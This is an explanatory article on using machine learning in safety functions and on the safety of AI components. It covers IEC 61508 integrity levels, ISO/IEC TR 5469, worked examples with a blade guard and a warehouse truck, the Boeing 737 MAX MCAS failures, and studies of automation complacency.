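# AI for safety and the safety of AI: using machine learning to make vehicles, aircraft, railways and industrial plant safer

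## Hazards, safety functions and learned components

AI for safety means using machine learning to reduce the harm that something else could cause, such as a car, an aircraft, a railway or a chemical plant. For example, trained software brakes cars before a collision and detects people who are too close to a machine. The safety of AI means keeping an AI system from causing harm through its own behaviour or failure. The two subjects overlap when people rely on an AI system for protection.

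Engineers had terms for protective equipment long before they began using machine learning in it. Most of these terms come from IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety equipment. The standards for cars, railways, machinery and process plants build on it. Its second edition dates from 2010, and a third should appear in early 2027, according to *Standards Development*, a web page by the 61508 Association, an industry group that promotes correct use of the standard.

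### A blade under a cover

IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2005), an introduction to the standard, uses the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a solid hinged cover. Workers lift the cover to clean the blade. Lifting it trips a switch that cuts power to the motor and applies a brake, so the blade stops before anyone can touch it.

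The blade is a hazard, meaning a potential source of harm, which covers injury and damage to health, property or the environment. These definitions appear in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report that applies the standard's terms to AI. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. The blade could amputate a hand or only bruise it, and workers might lift the cover many times a day or less than once a month. A machine that could amputate a hand and is cleaned every hour needs a more dependable brake than one that might occasionally bruise a knuckle.

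The IEC defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. It does not require zero risk, which no machine achieves. How much risk is tolerable is a social judgement that varies with the setting. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example that people accept different levels of risk from the same aircraft type in commercial service and in military use.

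The IEC calls the plant, machinery or vehicle that could do the harm the "equipment under control". Here it is the machine with its motor and blade. A safety function brings that equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a particular danger arises. For the blade, the safe state is standstill. Stopping does not always help; an aircraft in flight, for example, cannot stop. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives the example of chemical processes that need emergency cooling to stay safe.

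Protection counts as a safety function in this sense only if it has to respond to something. A sensor that switches off an overheating motor qualifies, but heat-resistant insulation on the same motor does not, even if it guards against the same hazard. The IEC also prioritises removing a hazard by design over adding a function to contain it.

Engineers derive the requirement for the blade from a hazard analysis, which determines what the function has to do, and a risk assessment, which determines how dependable it has to be. IEC gives the resulting requirement: when the cover lifts by 5 millimetres or more, the motor must lose power and the brake must come on so that the blade stops within 1 second, at safety integrity level 2. The engineers have to fix all of this before they design the protective system. The requirement applies to the whole chain of switch, circuit, motor and brake, because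 a worn-out brake would leave people unprotected even if the switch worked perfectly.

### Demands and integrity levels

A demand is an occasion that calls for the safety function. Each lift of the cover is one. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that the function does not respond when a demand comes, so a value of 0.01 means that about one lift in a hundred leaves the blade turning. IEC 61508 has four grades of reliability, the safety integrity levels (SILs). The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) sets them out for functions that face few demands:

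| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The risk reduction factor is one divided by the probability of failure. The figures in the table apply to low demand, which HSE defines as no more than once a year. They would apply to the blade if workers opened the cover only at an annual overhaul.

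If workers open the cover every day, engineers instead rate the function by dangerous failures per hour. They do this because the cover opens so often that a broken switch exposes someone to the blade almost at once, so people face the danger about as often as the switch breaks. The hourly scale runs from one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours (about 11 years) down to one in a billion hours.

A calculation by the 61508 Association shows where such numbers come from and how much they depend on assumptions. It concerns a function that protects a process plant against excess pressure. The function has three pressure sensors, any two of which can trigger it, duplicated or triplicated electronics, and two valves, either of which is enough. Adding up the parts gives a probability of failure on demand of 0.00129, or a risk reduction of 777. The valves contribute 0.00105 of that probability and the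 electronics about 0.000002. A higher allowance for faults that affect several sensors or input modules at once lowers the risk reduction to 717. Assuming that the yearly tests miss some hidden faults, including 15 percent of those in the valves, lowers it further to 295. The function stays within SIL 2 throughout, but the changed assumptions cut its calculated risk reduction by more than half with the same hardware.

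Safety credit is the risk reduction that a safety assessment counts on a function to deliver. A function can help to prevent accidents without receiving credit. For example, HSE does not normally treat an ordinary alarm, which prompts an operator to correct a problem, as safety-related equipment. But if the assessment counts on the same alarm and its operator together to fail less than once in ten demands, HSE treats both as a safety-related system, and the alarm has to meet SIL 1 or SIL 2. The operator is usually the weaker part, because HSE assumes that a person fails to act correctly on one demand in ten, or one in a hundred at best.

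Whoever claims credit has to justify it, commonly in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The author starts with one broad claim and divides it into smaller ones until each can be supported with evidence. For the blade, the broad claim might be that workers can clean the machine safely. The smaller claims would be that the switch opens before the cover has risen 5 millimetres, that the brake stops the blade in a second even with worn pads, and that nobody can easily tape the switch shut. Measurements, failure records and an inspection could support these. The stated setting matters as much as the evidence, because a brake that passes in a dry workshop may slip in a wet one.

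### Scores, thresholds and unfamiliar conditions

Suppose the plant wants to replace the cover with a camera above the blade and software that stops the motor when a hand comes near. Nobody can write reliable rules for telling a hand from a rag or a shadow based on pixels, so the developers use a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of written rules.

Developers collect thousands of images and label each one "hand" or "no hand". A training program then runs the images through a mathematical model, measures how far the model's answers are from the labels, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. According to the National Academies, a large model has millions or billions of these numbers, and training rarely brings the error to zero. Even a model that makes no errors on its training images may misclassify the next image from the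 camera.

For each new image the trained model produces a score, say between 0 and 1, and a higher score means a closer match to the images labelled "hand". A score does not stop a motor. The developers have to choose a threshold above which the machine stops, and there are two ways for it to go wrong. A missed danger is a demand to which the function does not respond, here a hand near the blade with a score below the threshold. A false intervention is a stop when there was no danger. With invented figures for one trained model, the choice might look like this:

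| Machine stops when the score exceeds | Hands missed, out of 1,000 | False stops per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | fewer than 1 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 40 |

Lowering the threshold detects more hands but also causes more unnecessary stops, and raising it does the reverse. To reduce both missed hands and unnecessary stops, the developers need a better model, more data or a better camera. The cover switch also has a setting, but an engineer can work out from the size of a finger why it should be 5 millimetres and not 50. A score of 0.5 has no such physical meaning, so the developers can only test it and count the errors.

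The counts can look poor beside the SIL table. The National Academies describe a 5 percent error rate on ImageNet, a well-known test of image recognition, as excellent, and contrast it with critical subsystems whose failure rates are below one in a billion. The comparison is rough because it sets errors per image against a reliability target that engineers normally state per hour. A hand moving towards the blade also appears in many images in a row, so a system that misses it in one may still detect the danger in another. Still, a function that failed on 5 percent of demands would fall in the SIL 1 band, below the SIL 2 that the blade requires.

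Any such count holds only for conditions like those of the test. Suppose the developers gathered their images in summer, when the cleaners worked bare-handed, and in winter the plant hands out dark gloves. The scores for gloved hands are lower, and more of them fall below the threshold. This is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in a learned component's training data and the conditions it operates in. The textbook chapter *Safety* notes that fog or poor light can have the same effect on software that reads traffic signs.

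A learned component's probability of failure on demand can rise even when nothing in the machine has broken. The camera still works, the software has not changed since the test, and a yearly wiring check would find no fault. The model may also give no warning, because it is difficult with current methods to tell whether a new image is close enough to the training data, according to the National Academies. More data does not automatically help. ISO/IEC warns that adding many common cases can make a model fit rare but equally real cases less well, and the rare cases are often the ones that matter for a safety function.

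### The missing specification

The software for the cover switch is short and easy to check. A programmer reads the requirement and writes an instruction that cuts the power and applies the brake when the switch opens. A tester lifts the cover 5 millimetres and times how long the blade takes to stop. On larger projects, engineers work in more steps, from requirements through specification and design to code, and then test against each step in reverse order. A reviewer can trace any requirement to its code and test, or any line of code back to its requirement.

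This tracing matters because the pressure calculation above covers only hardware, which breaks at random and at rates that engineers can look up. Software does not wear out. Its failures are systematic, meaning that a particular cause produces them every time and only a change to the design, or to the way people make or use the product, removes them. The draft third edition of the standard's general requirements, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), concedes that nobody can generally put a probability on systematic failures. It therefore lets developers treat the target figure as achieved once they have met all the standard's requirements. For software, a claim of SIL 2 is thus largely a claim about how people wrote and checked it.

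For the camera, engineers can still write the top of that chain, such as a requirement that the blade stop within a second when a hand comes within 20 centimetres. They can also check the bottom, which is ordinary code that multiplies and adds. Between the two, no document states which arrangements of pixels count as a hand, and if anyone could write one, the plant would not need a learned component. The labelled images take its place, but they are only examples and give no rule for any other image. *Safety* adds that developers may not even be able to define a correct answer. Two people labelling images could easily disagree about a fingertip half hidden behind a rag.

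ISO/IEC lists the lack of an advance specification among the problems of checking AI systems. It makes an exception where a known scientific relationship links the inputs to the output, because a model can then be transparent and complete enough for developers to show that it meets the safety requirements. Recognising hands does not meet this condition. The Institution of Engineering and Technology, a British professional body, concludes in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) that conventional good practice leaves a gap here, which developers will have to close with other kinds of safety argument.

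A missed hand is a systematic failure, like a software bug, because the same image will produce the same miss again. But the developers have no faulty line of code to correct. They can add images of gloved hands and retrain the model, which also changes the scores for bare hands, so they have to repeat the count.

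## Two questions: is the AI safe, and does it make something else safer?

If the camera system above the blade fails to detect a hand, the blade keeps turning and the cleaner is in the same danger as without the camera. But if the plant also lets the software restart the motor when it detects no hand, the same error would start a stationary blade while the cleaner's hand is there. The software would then be causing the danger rather than just failing to prevent it.

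An assessor therefore has to ask whether the AI makes something else safer, and also whether the AI is safe itself. The two questions need different evidence:

| | Does the AI make something else safer? | Is the AI itself safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the hazard | Other equipment, such as the blade | The AI system's own behaviour, such as a wrong restart |
| Baseline | The harm that occurs without the AI, with the existing guards and people | No harm from this source, since it would not exist without the AI |
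| Claim to show | Harm falls by a stated amount, after counting any harm the AI adds | The risk from the AI is tolerable in a stated setting |
| Dangerous error | A missed danger, and a false intervention where stopping can hurt someone | Any output that leads to harm |
| What remains if the AI fails | The original hazard and any other protection against it | Whatever else can stop or limit the AI |

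Whether an AI system makes a machine safer depends on what it is compared with. A camera that misses 15 hands in 1,000 makes an unguarded blade much safer, but it makes the machine less safe if it replaces a cover switch that meets SIL 2.

Engineers who disagree about AI sometimes have different questions in mind. In a mailing-list exchange in October 2025, Michael Kindermann, head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, wrote that anyone defending AI in a safety role today would have to explain why they took the risk, but that in future they might have to explain why they left out an AI that would have prevented an accident. Chambers (2025), in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, replied that the most effective way to reach the highest integrity level is to remove the AI altogether. Chambers was writing about cars driven by learned software.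 Removing that software removes its errors, although it brings back the human driver's, whereas removing an AI camera that guards a blade only leaves the blade unguarded.

### Three uses of AI in functional safety

ISO/IEC TR 5469, the technical report that applies the terms of IEC 61508 to AI, covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. The blade camera is an example of AI inside a safety function. A simple speed limiter on a robot arm controlled by learned software is a conventional safety function. A program that proposes where to mount sensors is a design tool, and its mistakes affect people only if engineers build them into the product.

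A successor series, TS 22440, keeps the three uses but expands the third, designing safety functions, to include checking them, according to BSI, the British standards body. The series was still in preparation in spring 2026, when ISO/IEC closed comments on a committee draft of the part containing worked examples. Engineers have little other guidance, because the established functional safety standards do not deal with AI, as ISO/IEC note, and some forbid it.

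TR 5469 also grades each application by how close the AI comes to the safety function:

- Level A is for AI inside a safety-related system. It is A1 if the AI can make the function's decisions automatically and A2 if it cannot, for example because it only runs diagnostics.
- Level B is for AI that engineers use only during development.
- Level C is for AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often a demand arises. It also includes AI that provides extra protection on which the acceptable level of risk does not depend.
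- Level D is for AI that engineers have separated so well that it cannot affect the safety function.

Because of Level C, a system's level can depend on whether the plant takes safety credit for it. The same camera with the same software can be at A1 in a plant that relies on it for safety and at C in a plant that treats it as extra protection.

### One truck, five arrangements

Suppose a truck carries pallets through a warehouse where people also walk. The hazard is that the truck hits someone, and its safe state is standstill. The owner could use AI in at least five ways. The levels below are an interpretation of the ISO/IEC definitions, which do not mention warehouse trucks.

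| Arrangement | Level | What remains if the AI fails |
|---|---|---|
| AI steers and a conventional scanner stops the truck | C | The scanner |
| A person drives and an AI camera stops the truck | A1 with safety credit, C without | The driver |
| A person drives and the AI camera only warns | A2 with safety credit, C without | The driver, without a warning |
| AI analyses near-miss footage offline | B if the results shape a safety function | All the protection on the truck |
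| AI both steers and stops the truck | A1 | Nothing on the truck |

When AI steers a truck, the software itself can create danger, for example by turning into a walkway. A conventional laser scanner limits the consequences. It times reflected light to measure the distance to nearby objects and cuts the drive when anything comes within a set boundary, so it does not have to recognise a person. The owner has to prove that the boundary exceeds the stopping distance of a fully loaded truck at top speed, that the scanner rarely fails, and that the steering software cannot switch it off or change the boundary.

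With that proof, the owner can accept a lot of poor steering, but not an unlimited amount. The IET warns that AI can place more demands on a safety system, and each demand is another chance for the system to fail. If the software steers the truck towards people twice as often as the previous driver did, and the scanner misses the same share of them, the truck will hit twice as many people.

When a person drives the truck and an AI camera can stop it, the hazard comes from the truck and its driver. The baseline is the number of collisions drivers have without the camera. The developers have to show that the camera stops the truck in time when the driver has not already braked. Drivers tend to overlook people who crouch in shadow or step out from behind shelving, and a camera may miss them for the same reasons. If it does, a test with thousands of clearly visible pedestrians would overstate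 the benefit. The developers also have to show that false stops do not throw pallets off the forks or annoy drivers so much that they tape over the lens.

A camera that only warns relies on the driver to brake. Suppose it detects 95 of every 100 people whom drivers overlook. If it could brake by itself in time, it would prevent 95 collisions. If drivers fail to act on one warning in ten, in line with HSE's usual assumption, it would prevent about 86. The warning also has to come earlier. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react at 2 metres per second covers 3 metres before touching the brake, so the camera has to detect people from 3 metres further away. The owner therefore has to test drivers as well as the camera, preferably at the end of a long shift and after many false warnings. The advantage of a camera that only warns is that a false detection does not trigger sudden braking, which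 could throw a pallet off the vehicle.

Software that searches months of footage for near misses cannot injure anyone directly, but it can mislead the safety team. If shelving hides a corner from the cameras, the software will report no near misses there, and the team may conclude that the corner is safe. The owner has to show that the software finds dangerous places that staff reports and spot checks do not, and that the team's resulting changes reduce near misses. If the team uses the findings to set the scanner's boundary, the software has helped to design a safety function. If the team moves a walkway instead, it has removed a hazard by design, and ISO/IEC offer no method for AI in that role.

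When AI both steers and stops the truck, the owner has to answer both questions, and the answers depend on each other. Suppose the steering software heads for a person in one encounter out of 1,000, and the stopping software misses one person in 100. If the two errors are independent, the truck fails to stop for someone in its path in one encounter out of 100,000. But if both functions use the same camera and model, both may miss a person half hidden behind a large box. In the worst case, every steering error coincides with a stopping error, and the truck fails to stop in one encounter out of 1,000. The owner has to prove either that the functions fail independently or that the combined system is reliable enough by itself. To claim that the truck is also safer than before, the owner has to compare it with one that a person drives. Self-driving cars raise the same two questions.

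### Other meanings of "AI safety"

People who use the phrase "AI safety" today usually mean the risks of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Its meaning was once closer to the engineering one. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) dealt with accidents, which it defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of AI systems.

The meaning of "safety" has since widened. Fearnley and Habli (2025) compare current usage with the definition in safety engineering in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*. They find that the word now also covers other kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and human extinction, and milder harm, such as effects on mental wellbeing. They do not judge whether the change is for the better.

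AI safety also covers deliberate misuse. The second International AI Safety Report, published by more than 100 experts in February 2026, deals with deepfakes, cyberattacks and biological threats, according to a summary by the law firm Hill Dickinson, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). By contrast, *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) uses "safety" in the older sense from critical systems, where it concerns the harm that a system may do to its environment.

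Evidence that AI is safe in one sense does not show that it is safe in another. For example, a language model's reliable refusal to help build a weapon does not indicate whether a camera will detect someone in a dark aisle. The subjects overlap when a company builds a general-purpose model into its truck. The company then has to assess how likely the model is to cause harm there, often without access to its internals or training data, as Habli (2024) points out in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*.

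AI security differs from both senses because it involves an attacker. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines AI safety as preventing unintended harm and AI security as resisting intentional attack. Its example is a message sent over a noisy line. The sender adds a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, and the receiver repeats the calculation to check whether noise has changed the message. A forger can alter the message and calculate a new checksum to match, so detecting forgery requires a code that depends on a secret key.

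Learned components have a similar weakness. People can alter an image so that it looks the same to a human but a classifier misreads it, and all AI classifiers seem to be susceptible, according to the Royal Society (2026). If the truck's camera misses one person in 100 in a fair test, the owner can expect about the same rate among ordinary pedestrians in similar conditions. But an attacker would look for a pattern that makes the camera fail every time, so the test result doesn't predict how often it would fail under attack.

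An attack can still end in an ordinary accident, as when someone takes over the steering and drives the truck into a worker. So although Habli and McDermid (2024), in *AI Safety*, distinguish safety from security by intent, they want hazard analysis to include attacks among the possible causes of harm. For the truck with a conventional scanner, that means checking whether someone who breaks into the steering computer can also access the scanner's settings.

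### Does safety belong only to whole systems?

Many safety engineers would object that neither question can be answered about an AI by itself. Habli calls safety a property of the whole system, which includes other software, hardware, the physical surroundings, the people involved and the organisation that uses the AI. For example, a model that processes camera images is safe or unsafe only when it is used on a particular truck, with particular brakes, in a warehouse with a particular layout. On this view, both questions reduce to whether the warehouse is acceptably safe with the AI in it.

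Recent work on safety cases takes this approach. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) builds the argument for an AI system around the whole system and covers ethical issues such as privacy as well as safety. *Assuring the safe deployment of AI-enabled robotics in industrial contexts* (Hawkins and McDermid, 2026) applies the same framework to autonomous factory vehicles and humanoid robots, combining ethics, system-level safety engineering and evidence about the AI in a single safety case.

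The objection is right about the final decision, because the owner runs one warehouse and has to decide whether people can work in it. It is also right that testing the camera model alone cannot settle either question, because worn brakes can cause an accident even if detection is perfect.

But one decision can depend on both claims, and either can be true when the other is false. A camera whose software never triggers the brake adds almost no danger of its own but protects nobody. Software that often steers towards people is unsafe, yet the warehouse may be acceptably safe because the scanner stops the truck. Someone who asked only whether the warehouse was safe could get the right answer in both cases and still not know what to fix or what they could safely remove. The owner could remove the camera without losing any protection, but removing the scanner would expose everyone to the bad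 steering.

An AI can also make frequent errors and still be worth using. The IET accepts that the benefits of AI may well outweigh an occasional wrong decision where the consequences are minor, or where the AI detects serious threats that nothing could detect before. It doubts this where the consequences are severe and established methods already keep the risk tolerable. Making that judgement requires separate estimates of the harm the AI prevents and the harm it causes.

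### Gains for some people, harm to others

*The AI Safety Paradox* (Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues, 2026) reviews 333 sources on critical infrastructure, workers and the environment. The review was written for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity that funds work on engineering safety. It found that measurable safety improvements from AI often come with new harms, some of which appear only slowly and some of which fall on people who do not share in the benefit.

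In warehouses, one of the review's examples, robots can prevent injuries by taking over heavy and hazardous work. But where robot pickers take the lead, the review cites reports from India, the United States and Britain of people losing bathroom breaks and facing a higher risk of repetitive injuries. Vision systems often need people to draw boxes around objects in thousands of images, and the review also describes data labellers in Kenya who earn as little as $5.42 for a day of up to 12 hours. If a truck's camera protects pedestrians in one country but depends on exploited labour in another, the term "AI for safety" seems too flattering.

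The review is better evidence that such harms exist than that they are common. The team limited its search to 20 days, included news reports and social media posts, and did not count how many safety applications had caused new harm. Some of its evidence also concerns automation in general, such as studies from China and the United States that link industrial robots to anxiety and depression. Most robots in such studies repeat programmed movements, and some of the distress came from fear of losing work or income. An owner can learn little from these findings about a camera that stops a truck with a human driver.

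Keeping the two questions separate helps to keep harms in view. "AI for safety" describes the AI's purpose, and AI used for that purpose can still fail or harm people. If an automated truck reduces collisions but sets a pace that injures pickers' backs, the owner has to report both results. The back injuries already count as harm under the IEC definition.

The owner also has to choose a baseline that does not hide the harm. The review describes a rebound effect in self-driving cars, where easier and cheaper travel leads people to travel further. The same could happen in a warehouse. If a camera cuts a truck's collisions per trip by 20 percent and the owner then schedules 25 percent more trips, the total number of collisions stays the same.

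Averages can hide harm too. Habli and McDermid describe a health-screening system that performs at least as well as the existing service overall but worse for patients with dark skin. A truck camera might be very good at detecting people who are standing but bad at detecting people who are kneeling at low shelves. If the owner raised the speed limit because the camera's average detection rate was good, stock checkers who kneel could be in more danger than before. Habli argues that anyone who calls a risk unacceptable must say to whom, and wants the people affected, or representatives they trust, to take part in the decision.

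The data labellers are harder to fit in, because no test of the truck would reveal how its supplier pays them. Habli and McDermid compare five ways of defining the scope of AI safety and prefer one centred on physical, psychological and environmental harm. It includes other problems, such as misinformation, where they contribute to such harm. Habli and McDermid also accept that a model may be "safe enough" to use even though its development raises serious ethical or legal concerns.

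The truck's owner needs information on both the camera's performance and the labellers' working conditions, because a good result on one doesn't excuse or rule out a bad result on the other. Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Levers for the Safe Adoption of AI* that organisations use their power as buyers to get this information, by asking suppliers about labelling conditions as well as about the data and the model.

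## How an added safety function lowers risk and how it can raise it

In a simple case, a one-line calculation can compare the injuries a safety function prevents with those it causes, and show which assumptions most affect the result.

### The sum for one camera

Suppose the plant mounts its camera above an uncovered blade. Workers reach towards the moving blade 10 times a year, and one reach in 10 injures someone. Let D be the number of demands (here, reaches) a year and h the chance that a demand causes an injury if nothing intervenes. Without the camera, the plant can expect a baseline of D·h = 10 × 0.1 = 1 injury a year.

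The camera stops the blade in time whenever it detects the hand. It fails to detect the hand in a share m = 0.01 of demands, so injuries from the blade fall to D·h·m = 0.01 a year.

Workers may also switch the camera off or cover its lens. If they do so for a share b of the time, the camera gives no protection during that time and misses a share m of demands during the rest, so the total share of demands that get no response is b + (1 − b)·m.

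False stops add harm of their own. A sudden stop might jam a half-cut workpiece, and someone could cut a hand while freeing it. Let F be the number of false stops a year with the camera always on, and g the chance that one of them injures someone. The camera can't stop the blade while it is off, so this adds (1 − b)·F·g. The whole sum is:

**yearly harm = D·h·[b + (1 − b)·m] + (1 − b)·F·g**

With 20 false stops a year, a g of 0.0001 and nobody bypassing the camera, the result is 0.01 + 0.002 = 0.012 injuries a year, or about one in 83 years. Other assumptions give very different results:

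| Situation | Expected injuries a year |
|---|---|
| No camera | 1 |
| Camera always on | 0.012 |
| Camera always on, workers reach in five times as often | 0.052 |
| Workers bypass the camera a tenth of the time | 0.11 |
| Both changes together | 0.55 |

Workers might reach in more often because they trust the camera to stop the blade, but they would have to reach in about 100 times as often before the camera stopped being worthwhile. Switching the camera off does more harm. If workers did that a tenth of the time, even a camera that never missed a hand would leave about 0.10 injuries a year, so a better model would hardly help.

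The formula also assumes that demands are equally frequent whether or not the camera is bypassed, which probably underestimates the risk. Workers are most likely to switch the camera off when they need to work near the blade. If half of the demands occurred during the tenth of the time when the camera is bypassed, the plant could expect about 0.51 injuries a year.

False stops of this blade injure hardly anyone, but if one in 20 hurt someone, they would cancel out the camera's whole benefit. False braking therefore matters more in a car on a busy road than in a fixed saw.

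False stops also affect what people think of the camera. It catches 99 hands in 100, but in a year it stops the blade for 9.9 real demands and 20 false ones, so only about a third of its stops are real. Suppose the developers lower the threshold, which halves the misses but triples the false stops to 60. The expected harm falls slightly, from 0.012 to 0.011, but only one stop in seven is now real. If the extra interruptions lead workers to switch the camera off 5 percent of the time, the harm rises to 0.060, so the threshold that does best in a test can do worse in the plant.

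All these numbers are invented. An m of 0.01 does not give the camera a safety integrity level, because ten demands a year is too many for the low-demand scale and a rating covers the whole chain, not just the camera.

### Two layers with one weakness

The plant could add a second camera that also misses one hand in 100. If the two cameras fail independently, both miss only once in 10,000 demands. But suppose a tenth of each camera's misses come from something that affects both, such as steam on the lenses. The chance that both miss is then 0.001 from shared causes plus 0.009 × 0.009 from separate faults, or about one in 900. The second camera therefore cuts misses by a factor of about nine instead of 100.

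Engineers call this common-cause failure, and the share of failures with a common cause is the beta factor. Adding a third identical camera would not help much, because steam would obscure it too. A cover switch would help more, since neither steam nor dark gloves affect it, although it would still depend on the same brake.

Two cameras with separate lenses, cables and computers will both miss gloved hands if their models were trained on the same photographs of bare hands. An added layer can also make the rest of the system harder to maintain. The IET warns that AI increases a system's complexity, which can reduce its integrity, especially when engineers later modify it.

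### When the protection became the hazard

The failures of the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX involved both false interventions and a common cause, although the system contained no AI. The aircraft's larger engines tended to push its nose up when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was already high. Boeing added MCAS to counter this. When a sensor reported too high an angle during manual flight with the flaps retracted, the software moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

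Boeing classed MCAS as an aid to stability and handling, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). But like a safety function, MCAS monitored for a dangerous condition and acted on it. It relied on one sensor at a time, and if that sensor's reading was still high five seconds after the pilots had corrected the nose, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

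On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots eventually stopped fully countering it, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 read 59 degrees higher than the right one, and 157 people died.

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. It rated the hazard "major", two grades below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would notice the movement and correct it promptly. Counting on the pilots as a second layer of protection meant assuming a low g in the formula.

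But the faulty sensor weakened that layer too. It set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and caused alerts about conflicting airspeed and altitude readings. The pilots had to work out what was wrong while these warnings continued and the nose kept dropping. Boeing's simulator tests had moved the stabiliser without simulating a failed sensor, so the test pilots did not face the other alerts.

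Pilots did provide some protection. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew faced the same fault, cut the power to the stabiliser motor, trimmed the aircraft by hand and landed. But two of the three flights with the fault that the NTSB describes crashed, so the assumption that pilots would cope was badly wrong.

The US aviation regulator's account of the aircraft's return to service (FAA, 2020) lists the design changes. MCAS now uses both sensors, which makes false activations less likely. It pushes the nose down only once each time the angle becomes high, and never so far that the pilots can't control the aircraft with the column. These limits make a false activation less dangerous. An alert that warns when the sensors disagree, which had worked only on aircraft with an optional display, became standard.

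Requiring agreement between sensors lowers F but can raise m, because a function that waits for two readings may fail to act when one sensor has broken. For MCAS that risk was worth accepting, given what a false activation could do.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blames the 737 MAX crashes on Boeing's lack of transparency and weak oversight by the FAA as well as on the sensor logic.

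### Relying on the function too much

Pilots, drivers and machine operators are often the other layer of protection, and an added safety function can change how they behave. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* distinguishes two errors that come from relying too much on automation: following a wrong recommendation, and failing to act because the automation gave no alert. For a plant with a warning camera, the main danger is that a driver takes the absence of a warning to mean that nobody is there.

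*The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026), a paper on AI in education, cites experiments by Skitka and colleagues with very reliable but imperfect aids. People with an aid did worse than people without one, and missed 55 percent of the events when the automation failed. The comparison matters more than the 55 percent, since unaided people also miss things.

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly people step in. In the experiment, 204 students controlled simulated air traffic for 90 minutes. The software resolved conflicts between aircraft by itself for half of the students. For the other half, it only highlighted pairs at the same altitude on converging paths, and the students had to decide which pairs would come too close. The software missed 6 of the 30 conflicts in each group.

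Students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts that it missed. An aircraft at 510 knots, a speed displayed in the simulation, flies about 1.7 nautical miles in that time, or about a third of the required separation of 5 nautical miles. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the missed conflicts they resolved.

The experiment also gives little evidence that trust itself is the problem. Students resolved more of the missed conflicts when they trusted the software more than they usually did, and fewer when they felt more tired or overloaded. An earlier study by the same group, however, found that rising trust slowed people down. Neither result shows what would happen in a real control room, where trained controllers might go months between failures instead of about 15 minutes. The experiment had no group without automation,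 so it cannot show whether either version was better than no automation.

Evidence from real roads suggests that drivers pay less attention when they use partial automation. In *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, describes two month-long studies it conducted with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Both involved systems that steer within a lane and control speed while the driver watches the road.

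In one of them, 29 people drove a Volvo. All three groups of drivers ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with the automation than without it. This distraction increased during the month in two groups, but not in the third, which was already distracted more than 30 percent of the time. People may also have switched the automation on where the road was easy, and been more willing to do these things there anyway.

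In the other study, 14 people drove a Tesla for about 12,000 miles on Autopilot and triggered 3,858 attention warnings. Between the first and fourth weeks, the rate of initial warnings rose by 26 percent, while the rate of warnings that escalated fell by 64 percent. Drivers looked away from the road more often around the warnings but had learned to nudge the wheel in time to prevent escalation, so the drop in escalations doesn't show that they had become more attentive. IIHS says the effect on safety is hard to measure, and neither study counted crashes.

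### Alarms that are usually false

For a truck camera that only warns, m has to include the warnings the driver ignores. Suppose the camera misses one person in 100, and false alarms lead the driver to ignore three warnings in 10 instead of one in 10. The share of people missed then rises from about 11 percent to about 31 percent, although the camera is as accurate as before.

False alarms are common in air traffic control. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62 percent of conflict alerts and 91 percent of minimum-altitude warnings in US en-route control were nuisance alerts. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts in West African upper airspace over 11 months to be false.

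It is less clear whether false alerts make people ignore real ones. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), student pilots did a tracking task similar to flying while an alert helped them watch for other aircraft. As false alerts became more common, the students complied with fewer alerts but did better at the tracking task. They seem to have shifted their attention to the more useful task, which is sensible unless an alert is real.

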